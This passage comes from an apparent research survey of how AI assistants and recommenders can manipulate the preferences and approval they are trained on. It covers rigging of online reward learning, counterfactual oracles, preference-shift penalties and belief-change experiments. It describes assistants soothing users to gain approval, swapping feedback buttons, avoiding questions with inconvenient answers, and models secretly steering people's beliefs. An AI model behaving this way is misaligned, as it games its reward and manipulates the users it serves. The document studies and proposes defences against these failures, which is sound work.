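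They had better results with *shielding*, which allows the agent to influence its opponent but rejects any policy that a separate check finds deceptive. The check examined every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny. It also required a precise definition of deception, whereas the path-specific method needs only a list of the paths to block.

Advice is much closer to the second game than to the first. An assistant that tells Alice her dinner contains 900 calories can help her only by changing what she believes. If developers treat her whole cognitive state as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for informing her. If they treat only her preferences as delicate, it can still earn her approval by persuading her that calories don't matter.

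None of these experiments involved a language model. In their work on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues trained language models and used the same analysis of control incentives, but they removed the incentive by shortening the optimisation horizon. That approach doesn't require a model of how a person's preferences would have developed. A path-specific objective for an assistant would require such a model for every user, along with some way to observe preferences that people may not be able to report accurately.

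### Deciding what is off limits

Developers must decide before training which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The objective protects only those parts. In the news experiment, it intentionally did not protect users' loyalty from change. But in the original simulation, the audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. An assistant trained on ratings could similarly improve its average by driving away the users who are hardest to please, without changing anyone's preferences.

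Marking too much as off limits also causes problems. If pupils' tastes are off limits, a tutor gets no credit for teaching a child to enjoy poetry, although it may still do so by accident. The developers could exempt a taste for poetry, but they would then have to decide which other tastes a tutor may cultivate. That would require them to rank some of people's preferences, which they adopted the method to avoid.

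## Learning what people would have approved without the system

A path-specific objective makes a system plan as if certain parts of a person would not respond to it, and developers have to list those parts beforehand. With uninfluenceable learning, the system instead keeps learning what the person wants, but what it learns is a fact that its actions can't change. Alice's January ratings are such a fact, so a frozen preference model gives some protection, but the ratings go out of date. What she would have said in April without the assistant is also a fact the assistant can't change, and it reflects her new doctor's advice.

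### A child who asks a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn a reward function while already acting to maximise it. A *history* $h_n$ is the full sequence of the system's $n$ actions and the observations that follow them. A learning process $\rho$ takes a complete history and gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability:

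$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The learning process for Alice's assistant forms beliefs about what she wants from a history of the assistant's replies and her ratings. Because the assistant chooses its replies, it may be able to make the process infer a goal that is easier to achieve.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal and earns the child 10, while medicine earns 1. How much the child can influence the result depends on how the parents would answer.

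| What the child knows about the parents | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

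In the last row, the child earns 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father, so the child asks the mother and in effect chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask.

A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the reward function that the system should expect to learn. Let $\xi$ be the system's initial beliefs about its environment and $h_m$ the history so far. The expected reward function under a policy $\pi$ is

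$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

and the process is unriggable if this is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. In the first two rows it is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, whichever parent the child asks.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. The environment settles which reward function is right, and the system only finds out which environment it is in. If $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is right in environment $\mu$, then

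$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The first row fits this formula because both parents would give the same answer, so asking either reveals it, but the second row doesn't fit. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right, which is only justified if banking is right in every family where she would say so, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, medicine must also be right in this family. The environment therefore can't have determined which career is right, so the child's choice of parent determines it.

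### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because someone who updates correctly on evidence can't expect the evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction, whatever evidence they decide to collect.

An unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both. Finding the counterpart may require a larger set of possible environments.

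The second row shows how artificial the counterpart can be. Let $R_B$ be the banker's reward function and $R_D$ the doctor's. In families where both parents would say "banker", the counterpart treats $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ as the right reward function, and where they disagree it uses $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. A child who hears "banker" from the mother gives these two functions equal weight, and their average is $R_B$. But no parent recommended the first function, which subtracts half of the doctor's reward. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who has only checked that a process is unriggable.

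### Steering, inverting and refusing to learn

A riggable process can lead a system to choose something that is worse by every goal it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because that leaves 9 points, while asking the father gives only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process can't lead to this behaviour. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to it after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

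Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white, with a reward if white wins, or as black, with a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it swaps. An assistant could do something similar by exchanging the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons before anyone used them. If it expected equal numbers of each, the swap wouldn't change what it learned on average, but it would learn the opposite of what each person meant.

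Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, money that gave a banker a reward of 10, and a stethoscope that gave a doctor a reward of 1. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent valued both careers equally until it reached a parent, then adopted that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received under a default policy of going to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct.

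| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

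In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear the answer before it counts. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both, because the money is worth half of 10 while the agent remains officially undecided. An assistant could similarly avoid asking Alice a question if it predicts an inconvenient answer.

The third row is less clearly a failure. If the researchers had chosen a default policy of asking the father, the standard agent's 5.2 would have been correct. The default determines whose answer counts, and the method includes no rule for choosing it.

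### Treating approval as evidence

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In one of them, *direct learning*, the system treats the user's true reward function as an unknown fact and her feedback as evidence about it. The system then has no reason to distort the feedback, because it would learn less about the reward function if it did.

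A system can learn what people would have approved without it only if it interprets their feedback correctly. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want to keep to her plan or to relax it. Before the system soothes her, she approves of a burger 10 per cent of the time if she wants to keep to the plan and 90 per cent of the time if she wants to relax it. After soothing, she approves 90 per cent of the time either way. A system that accounts for this learns nothing about what she wants from her approval after soothing, and still assigns each possibility a probability of 50 per cent.

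Now suppose the developers' formula for interpreting ratings ignores soothing, although the assistant has learned from experience that soothing raises approval. After each approval, the formula puts the chance that she wants to relax her plan at 90 per cent, and after each disapproval at 10 per cent. If the assistant soothes her first, the belief it can expect to end up with is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

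instead of 0.5, so the process is riggable.

The designers have to specify a formula for how Alice's feedback depends on what she wants. More data can't correct this formula, because nobody observes her true reward function to compare it with her ratings. A common choice assumes that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe feedback that a system has tampered with.

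### Counterfactual reward functions

The second way is to have the system predict what Alice would have said under a different policy, which avoids having to define what she truly wants. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function written on paper and sealed in an envelope. If the system is told to maximise the reward function that someone put there an hour ago, it can't influence what that function is. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, it can still write a note, but doing so doesn't change which function it has to maximise.

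Everitt and colleagues call the result a *counterfactual reward function*. Let $R_t$ be the reward function that the user's feedback has actually produced by step $t$, and $\tilde R_t$ the one it would have produced if the system had followed a fixed safe policy, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. The system replaces the first sum below with the second:

$$\sum_t R_t(s_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_t \tilde R_t(s_t)$$

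The states $s_t$ are still the real ones. In the causal diagram, most variables have two copies, one for what actually happens and one for what would happen under the safe policy.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that if it had followed this policy, the user would have corrected the program to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It doesn't gain by avoiding the user, because the predicted correction applies whether or not the user makes it.

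Using the counterfactual also reduces lock-in. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences, a system with a frozen model keeps showing him conspiracy content. But if the system did nothing, Bob would return to his natural state after one step. A counterfactual reward function therefore gives conspiracy content 100 at the first step and −100 at every later step, so the best policy shows it only once.

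Carroll and colleagues analyse this objective under the name *natural shifts reward* and find that it can still lead to unwanted influence. If Derek's assistant does nothing, he never tries living as a poet, so he never learns that he dislikes it and goes on wanting it. The assistant, guided by what that Derek wants, pushes the real Derek into a life that makes him miserable. Similarly, the clickbait reader would have stayed trusting without clickbait, so the objective keeps scoring clickbait as he would have if he still trusted it.

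As with a frozen model, an assistant whose reward depends on what Alice eats could also still gain by making her anxious about food.

### Counterfactual oracles

A counterfactual reward function requires predicting what would happen in a situation that doesn't occur. With Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, that situation sometimes does occur, because the oracle's answer is occasionally hidden from everyone and it earns reward only on those occasions.

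To apply this to approval, a developer could ask a predictor what each user will choose for dinner in a month if the assistant gives them no advice. The developer would then switch the assistant off for the month for a few randomly chosen users and compare the predictions with what they chose. The predictor would be scored only on these users, so influencing the others wouldn't improve its score. The assistant has to be off for as long as the period of influence the developer wants to exclude. For example, hiding one reply from Alice in April wouldn't remove the effect of three months of soothing.

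In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposed a related method for human feedback in which an evaluator labels a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has acted. If the system can't predict which cases will be checked, it can't behave well only in those. He considers the method close to ordinary good practice. But random selection alone doesn't stop an output from influencing the evaluator who rates it.

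*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds the missing condition that people must produce the label without seeing the system's output. Alice would write down what she wants for dinner, and a program would compare her answer with the assistant's hidden suggestion. This protects her judgement but loses the main advantage of approval training, which is that people can recognise a good answer they could not have written. A comment on the post describes a further problem when several groups each run their own oracle. If each of three oracles hides 1 per cent of its answers independently, all three are hidden together only once in a million times, so each would learn mostly from a world that the other two are influencing. The groups could avoid this by hiding their answers at the same times.

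Hidden and visible predictions can differ greatly in accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose when it always predicted two boxes, because people moved towards that choice, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Training on visible predictions could reward a system for moving people towards what it predicts, which can't happen if the predictions are hidden.

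A drawback of counterfactual oracles is that their answers are often wrong once people have read them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, the oracle forecasts 6 for a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, because the company would then make 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of the forecast, which is 10.5.

Two later designs don't need to hide real answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the oracle plans using a model in which nobody reads its answer. People can therefore read every real answer, but the oracle has to rely on its model for what would happen if they didn't. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, with no reward for anything its published predictions bring about. The dataset would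 record what most sources say as claims that someone made. Alice's rating would enter as "Alice said she was happy with the burger". The predictor would have to explain why she said it, and soothing is one possible explanation.

For predictions that affect their own outcome, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen if it published each possible answer. If several answers would come true once published, separate, auditable code chooses between them. They set out what labelling sources must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. The consequences of published predictions can also enter the dataset for a later training run. That dataset would include ratings from people whom the earlier predictor had influenced, and the later predictor would have to identify those ratings as influenced.

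### When the prediction is wrong

Alice lives through April only once, so nobody can check what she would have said under the other policy. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system can still estimate her answer if the causes of her feedback can be learned and work the same way under both policies. Developers could estimate average answers by withholding the assistant from some users, and other methods estimate a baseline from existing data. An average across users still leaves each person's answer uncertain.

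Mistakes are hard to correct because the system may discount the person's objections. Suppose Alice says in April that she has thought it over and wants a less strict diet. If the assistant wrongly predicts that she would not have said so without its influence, it attributes her request to that influence and carries on with the strict diet. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the safe policy never orders burgers, Alice would have no reason under that policy to say "stop ordering burgers", so the system may ignore her if she does say it.

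They also warn that both forms of uninfluenceable learning leave the system with an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, but it could lead the system to interrogate someone forcefully about their preferences.

### Settling the question in advance

The parent example doesn't specify what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that has to ask a user for a secret password. It benefits when the user enters the right one, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it. An assistant could similarly ask Alice, "You'd be happier with the burger, wouldn't you?" A default policy of asking her therefore has to specify how to word the question, when to ask it and what to tell her first.

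Counterfactual oracles also need precise questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. An automatic system could not measure the answer to "Will Alice be better off?" a month later.

Developers would normally fix such gaps as they found them. But Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the system may be able to influence the modifications. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system plans as if its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to resist or encourage changes, and users can switch it to a simpler method if the counterfactual one causes trouble.

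### What people learn from the system

Relying on what people would have approved without the system excludes the effects of good advice along with those of manipulation. Suppose the assistant tells Alice that grapefruit interferes with her medicine, and she stops wanting it for breakfast. Without the assistant, she would not have known this and would still approve of grapefruit, so an assistant that followed those preferences would keep serving it. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of relying on how people would have changed naturally, because it rules out the system helping them do better than that.

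The safe policy can include interacting with the person. In the grid of rocks and diamonds it visits the user, and in the parent experiment it asks the mother. Alice's developers could choose one that tells her about her medicine and answers factual questions. The counterfactual Alice would then know about grapefruit, and her preferences would reflect it. But the developers would have to decide beforehand which conversations are safe, and the real assistant might find a better explanation that changes her mind for good reasons. Her new view would not count unless the safe policy would also have led her to it.

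### People whom earlier systems have influenced

The counterfactual "if we had not switched you on" removes only one system's influence, starting when that system is switched on. If a new assistant replaces the old one in April, its counterfactual starts with an Alice who has already had three months of soothing. Her approval of fast food remains in that counterfactual, so the new assistant would follow it.

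Developers could start the counterfactual at an earlier date, but there may be no suitable one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also compares people's preferences with a reference course of development, and notes that the appropriate reference depends on cultural and developmental context. For a teenager who has talked to AI systems since she was eight, a life without them would mean a different childhood, and probably different interests and friends. Her assistant would have to predict the wishes of a person who never existed and act on those instead of hers.

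Developers would also have to decide how many other systems to remove. If they imagine switching off only one user's assistant, her friends' assistants still influence her through her friends. Switching off everyone's assistants would remove that influence, but developers would then have to predict what she would approve of in a society without assistants, which no longer exists.

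## Measuring how far a system has shifted people's preferences

A developer who can't remove every incentive for a system to influence people could still estimate how much it would shift their preferences, then reject or penalise it if the shift is too large. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for a recommender before its release, using only the kind of records companies already keep.

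### Predicting how a new recommender would change its users

A recommender's logs record what it showed each person and what they clicked, but not what they wanted. To get from clicks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe a person's preferences at step $t$ with a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item with a matching list, $x$. The product $x^\top u_t$ is the person's engagement with the item, which is high when the item has the features they like. A *choice model* then turns engagement into clicks:

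$$P(\text{click on } x) \propto P(x \text{ in the list})\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

The first factor is how common that kind of item is in the list on screen, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick what engages them most. With two equally common items, the expression is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models.

A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from the lists they were shown and the items they clicked. During training, the choice model converts that estimate into a predicted click, which the program compares with the real one. The training data doesn't include anyone's preferences, but the network has to track how they change to predict clicks well.

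The developer can then try out a recommender that nobody has used yet:

1. Estimate a person's current preferences from their real history.
2. Have the new recommender choose a list of items.
3. Draw a simulated click from the choice model.
4. Add the list and the click to the history, estimate the preferences again, and return to step 2.

Many such runs give a forecast of how the whole group of users would change. The forecast becomes less reliable if the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the logs.

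It also starts from people as they are now, after the old recommender has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second version. One network uses a person's later clicks to estimate what they wanted at the start, and another simulates how they would have changed from there under a different recommender. For Alice, this would mean using her April orders to estimate her January tastes, then simulating three months without soothing. The simulation loses some accuracy because the first network recovers only her early preferences, not the rest of her state of mind.

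### Distance from a safe course of change

Carroll and colleagues don't try to list every bad change. They choose a few courses of change that they trust, called *safe shifts*, and measure how far a recommender's users depart from them. If $x_t^\pi$ is the item a person chooses at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $u_t^\pi$ the preferences they have by then, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

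The distance is the person's total engagement with the items they chose, minus the engagement those items would have received if the person's preferences had followed the safe course. This is very close to the definition of induced approval, added up over time. In the three-step example with Bob, his actual ratings of the conspiracy content total 100, while natural Bob's would have totaled −300, so the distance is 400.

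$D$ is negative when people get less out of what they chose than they would have with their safe preferences, so it is not strictly a distance. $D$ also covers only the items people chose, so a recommender that put someone off opera while showing them only recipes could score zero.

The simplest safe baseline is the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since it treats every change as suspicious, and a system that minimised the distance from this baseline would try to keep people as they were. Their other baseline, *natural preference shifts*, is meant to allow for ordinary changes of taste. Ideally, it would track how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and absorb all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so they approximate it with a recommender that picks items at random.

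Neither baseline distinguishes bad changes from good ones. A pupil who came to love poetry through an AI tutor, for example, would be far from both. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation and treat a large distance as a reason to investigate.

### The penalised recommender

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because only a simulation let them compare estimated preferences with true ones. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The simulation used a model from economics in which users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with what they expect to see. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable around two points on the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users' preferences toward those points.

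The table gives total engagement with the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences. The first two recommenders maximise ordinary engagement, one at the next step only and the other over a long horizon. The penalised recommender also has a long horizon but maximises the sum of all three rows.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Next step only | Long horizon | Long horizon, penalised |
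|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender is the best by the usual measure, but its users would have got nothing from the same items if they had kept their initial preferences. Its distance from those preferences is 7.57, about twice that of the recommender that looks only one step ahead. The penalty brings the distance down to −0.93 and lowers engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss of engagement as slight, though a company might disagree.

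These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used the learned model of users to both train and score recommenders, the penalised one still scored higher, as it did by the true preferences. The scores were less accurate than the ranking. Judged by natural preferences, the unpenalised recommender's estimated score was 1.48 and its true score was −1.83. The method could therefore help a developer choose between two recommenders, but it might also make a harmful one look harmless.

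Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a recommender does better by changing users' preferences, so the results are not evidence that real recommenders change people's preferences. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users did not have.

### Objectives that build in the baseline

In the penalised objective, a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh a shift in preferences. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues analyse stricter objectives that use the natural reward evolution, the course a person's cognitive states would take if the system did nothing. The *natural shifts reward* scores each step by the states the person could have been in by then, weighted by how likely each one was:

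$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This is the objective that pushes Derek into poetry. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Without this influence, he would still have wanted two, so the result is a complete success under this objective. But the man is now anxious and short of his new target, and his own score falls from −1 to −5.

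*Constrained real-time reward* goes back to scoring each step by the person's state at the time, but allows only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Under this objective, the assistant leaves the man alone, and he keeps drinking one unit. It also leaves Bob and Derek alone. In all five of the paper's examples, the best policy is inaction, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction for the clickbait recommender.

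This is partly because the examples are small and offer few actions that leave the person unchanged. But a real assistant would have the same difficulty, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. If the assistant tells Alice that her dinner has 900 calories, she gains a belief she would not otherwise have, and the policy breaks the constraint. The two distributions must also match exactly, so a tiny change in the probability of one mood rules out a policy just as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist does.

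The constraint can also be too weak, because it compares probabilities rather than what happens to a particular person. Suppose Alice has an even chance of relaxing her diet by April, depending on which doctor she sees. An assistant that always reversed the outcome would leave the chance at 50 per cent and could satisfy the constraint, even though it changed her mind in every case.

Carroll and colleagues propose a third objective, *ParetoUD*, that permits some influence. A policy qualifies if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. From the qualifying policies, the system picks one where switching to another policy could raise one version's rating only by lowering another's. Under this objective, an assistant could teach Alice a recipe that she would welcome by both her January and April standards. But natural Bob objects to any conspiracy content,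 so inaction is again the only option. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the personal trainer may not nudge her either. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction qualifies, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### When choices can't reveal a bias

All these objectives require knowing what people want, but logs record only what they did. The 2022 paper acknowledges that several sets of preferences could produce exactly the same clicks. In the simulation, assuming that preferences lie on a circle was enough to identify the correct ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some cases no amount of data on choices can determine which preferences people have.

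In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. Before each choice, the person draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. A biased person does the same but misperceives some of the results. They see a success as a success with probability $u$, and a failure as a success with probability $v$. If an option's true success rate is $\mu_k$, the rate they perceive is

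$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1 - \mu_k)$$

Imagine a cook with two recipes that turn out well 60 and 40 per cent of the time. He recognises every success but also takes half of his failures for successes, so $u = 1$ and $v = 0.5$. The rates he perceives are

$$0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

A second cook has no bias, and her recipes really do succeed 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Both cooks see apparent successes at the same rates, so if they start with the same beliefs, any sequence of choices is equally likely from either. Someone who sees only a cook's choice of recipes can't tell which cook it is, however long they watch. Any method of guessing will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two cooks.

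Biechy and colleagues checked this with simulated users. Several classifiers, given up to 800 choices from each user, identified the biased users 50 per cent of the time. An observer who also saw the true results could tell the biased users from the unbiased ones.

The theorem covers a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the person already believes. With confirmation bias, people dismiss more of an option's failures the surer they are of it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a person with this bias can get stuck on a worse option forever, but they leave open whether choices alone can reveal the bias.

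Their paper is about cognitive biases people already have, so applying it to approval that a system caused is an inference. Suppose Alice orders more burgers in April than she did in January. The assistant may have lowered her standards, or the burgers may have improved. If both explanations predict the same orders, we can't tell from her order history which is right, just as we can't tell from the cooks' choices.

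The comparison is limited because a company knows more than the observer in the theorem. It can collect ratings and some results, and it can withhold the assistant from randomly chosen users to see how their choices differ. The theorem shows that, in cases like the cooks', an observer cannot learn the answer from records of choices without further information or assumptions. The choice model in the 2022 method is one such assumption. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates remained fairly accurate when they used a somewhat wrong model, and that a worse model predicted clicks less accurately, which would alert a developer to the problem. The developer would get no such warning with the biased cook, because a model that treats him as unbiased predicts his choices perfectly.

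### What an active test costs

An observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. Biechy and colleagues have the observer make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person soon stops choosing it, while someone with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it.

In simulations, the two kinds of user became 90 per cent distinguishable after 16 rounds when the observer also forced people to keep choosing the option. A gentler version, which made the option fail only when people chose it themselves, took 27 rounds but imposed about 10 failures on an unbiased user instead of 16.

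Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for a real product, because people would become frustrated or leave. They also say that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and should test in low-stakes settings with participants' consent and evidence participants can verify. Someone who sticks with an option may be right about it.

The test doesn't work for every bias. It can't distinguish an unbiased person from one who recognises all failures but overlooks some successes, because both see forced failures the same way. Biechy and colleagues leave open which tests would work for fixed biases like the cook's, where some failures are mistaken for successes.

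A comparable test for Alice could use real evidence, such as her blood test results. If she rated the soothing replies lower after seeing the results, her earlier rating had depended partly on a mistaken belief about her health. If her rating stayed the same, her standards might have changed, or she might never have cared much about the results. A rating from January would help distinguish those two explanations.

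### Asking people whether they have changed

A simpler approach is to ask people whether their preferences have shifted, but they may not know. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. Four times, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain their choice. They did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

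Some people then praised the answer they had rejected. One person picked one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

The swaps did not erase people's original preferences. About a third of the explanations fitted the answer the person had chosen, and only a fifth clearly fitted the substitute. The page showed one answer at a time, which made a swap harder to spot than on platforms that show both at once. The experiment is better evidence that people will defend a preference someone attributes to them than that they had no preference of their own.

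Most people in PRISM-X still endorsed the statements they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave. This is some evidence that their preferences were stable, but Wu's result suggests that some of them might have agreed with any reasonable statement presented as their own. Asking them to write a new statement before showing them the old one would have been a stricter test.

To test whether developers would notice wrong labels, Wu also swapped some at random before training reward models. Swapping 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the gap in a larger model took 33 per cent. The usual check, how often the model's scores match people's choice of the better answer, barely detected the problem. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the small model's agreement with people fell by less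 than one percentage point.

Induced approval could be even harder to detect. Wu measured agreement on a separate set of labels that nobody had altered. If an assistant has changed the standards of the people who supply both the training and test labels, a reward model can learn the new standards and score well on the test.

### Recording beliefs before and after a conversation

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by recording their views before and after they talk to a model. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, talk to one of six models, and rate the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the policies, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The control group is needed because people rarely give identical answers twice, and because talking to any chatbot might affect opinions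 about chatbots, which half the topics were about.

After people discussed the policies with the models, their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.30 points on proposals about AI. These shifts were significantly larger than those after the travel conversations, and 44 per cent of people felt that the discussion had changed their views.

Hewitt and colleagues then compared these changes with changes that many people would trust, those from earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The resulting changes serve much the same purpose as a safe shift, but they happened in real people, so nobody has to simulate them.

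The models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls, while the travel conversations did not. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together, whereas the models left the gap about the same. So matching the polls on average opinion doesn't mean the models changed people in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same shifts by very different means.

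Reading people's conversations with a system is a poor substitute for asking them what they believe before and after. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, which in some cases had a hidden aim. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people.

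Other evidence suggests caution about simulating belief change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* compares models with 391 people who rated their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. The models did poorly, which is a problem for any method that needs a simulated Alice, including path-specific objectives that use a policy baseline.

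A before-and-after difference can also mislead without a suitable control group. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. Agreement with the belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 among people who had an ordinary chat window, and by 3.3 points among those whose window flagged the model's tactics as it used them.

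The 12-point gap is good evidence that the warnings worked, though some people may have given a lower second rating because they knew the model was manipulative. The 15.3 points are a less reliable measure of the model's influence, because everyone talked to the same manipulative model and the study offered people topics on which their first ratings were low. Ratings selected for being low tend to rise the second time even if nothing happens in between.

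These studies measure beliefs about the world or about policy, whereas induced approval concerns how a person judges a system's output. An experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that the definition of induced approval requires. Participants wrote a social media post and rated how likely they were to share it, then rated the same post again after talking to a model. The post had not changed, so a different rating had to come from a change in the person or their circumstances, or from chance. A developer could have people rate a fixed set of an assistant's replies before and after using the assistant, and compare the results with those of people who had not used it.

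That study measures belief in a conspiracy theory before the conversation, after it, and again after the researchers explain the experiment. *Just the Facts* (2026) also measures a conspiracy belief before and after people talk to an AI, but its conversations reduce such beliefs. A ten-point rise in one study and a ten-point fall in the other would be shifts of the same size, so a penalty based only on size would treat them equally.

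## Which influences leave approval valid

We cannot tell from the size or cause of a change in someone's preferences whether the change was for the better. To decide which system-caused approval to trust, we therefore need a test for whether an influence is legitimate.

### One model, two stories

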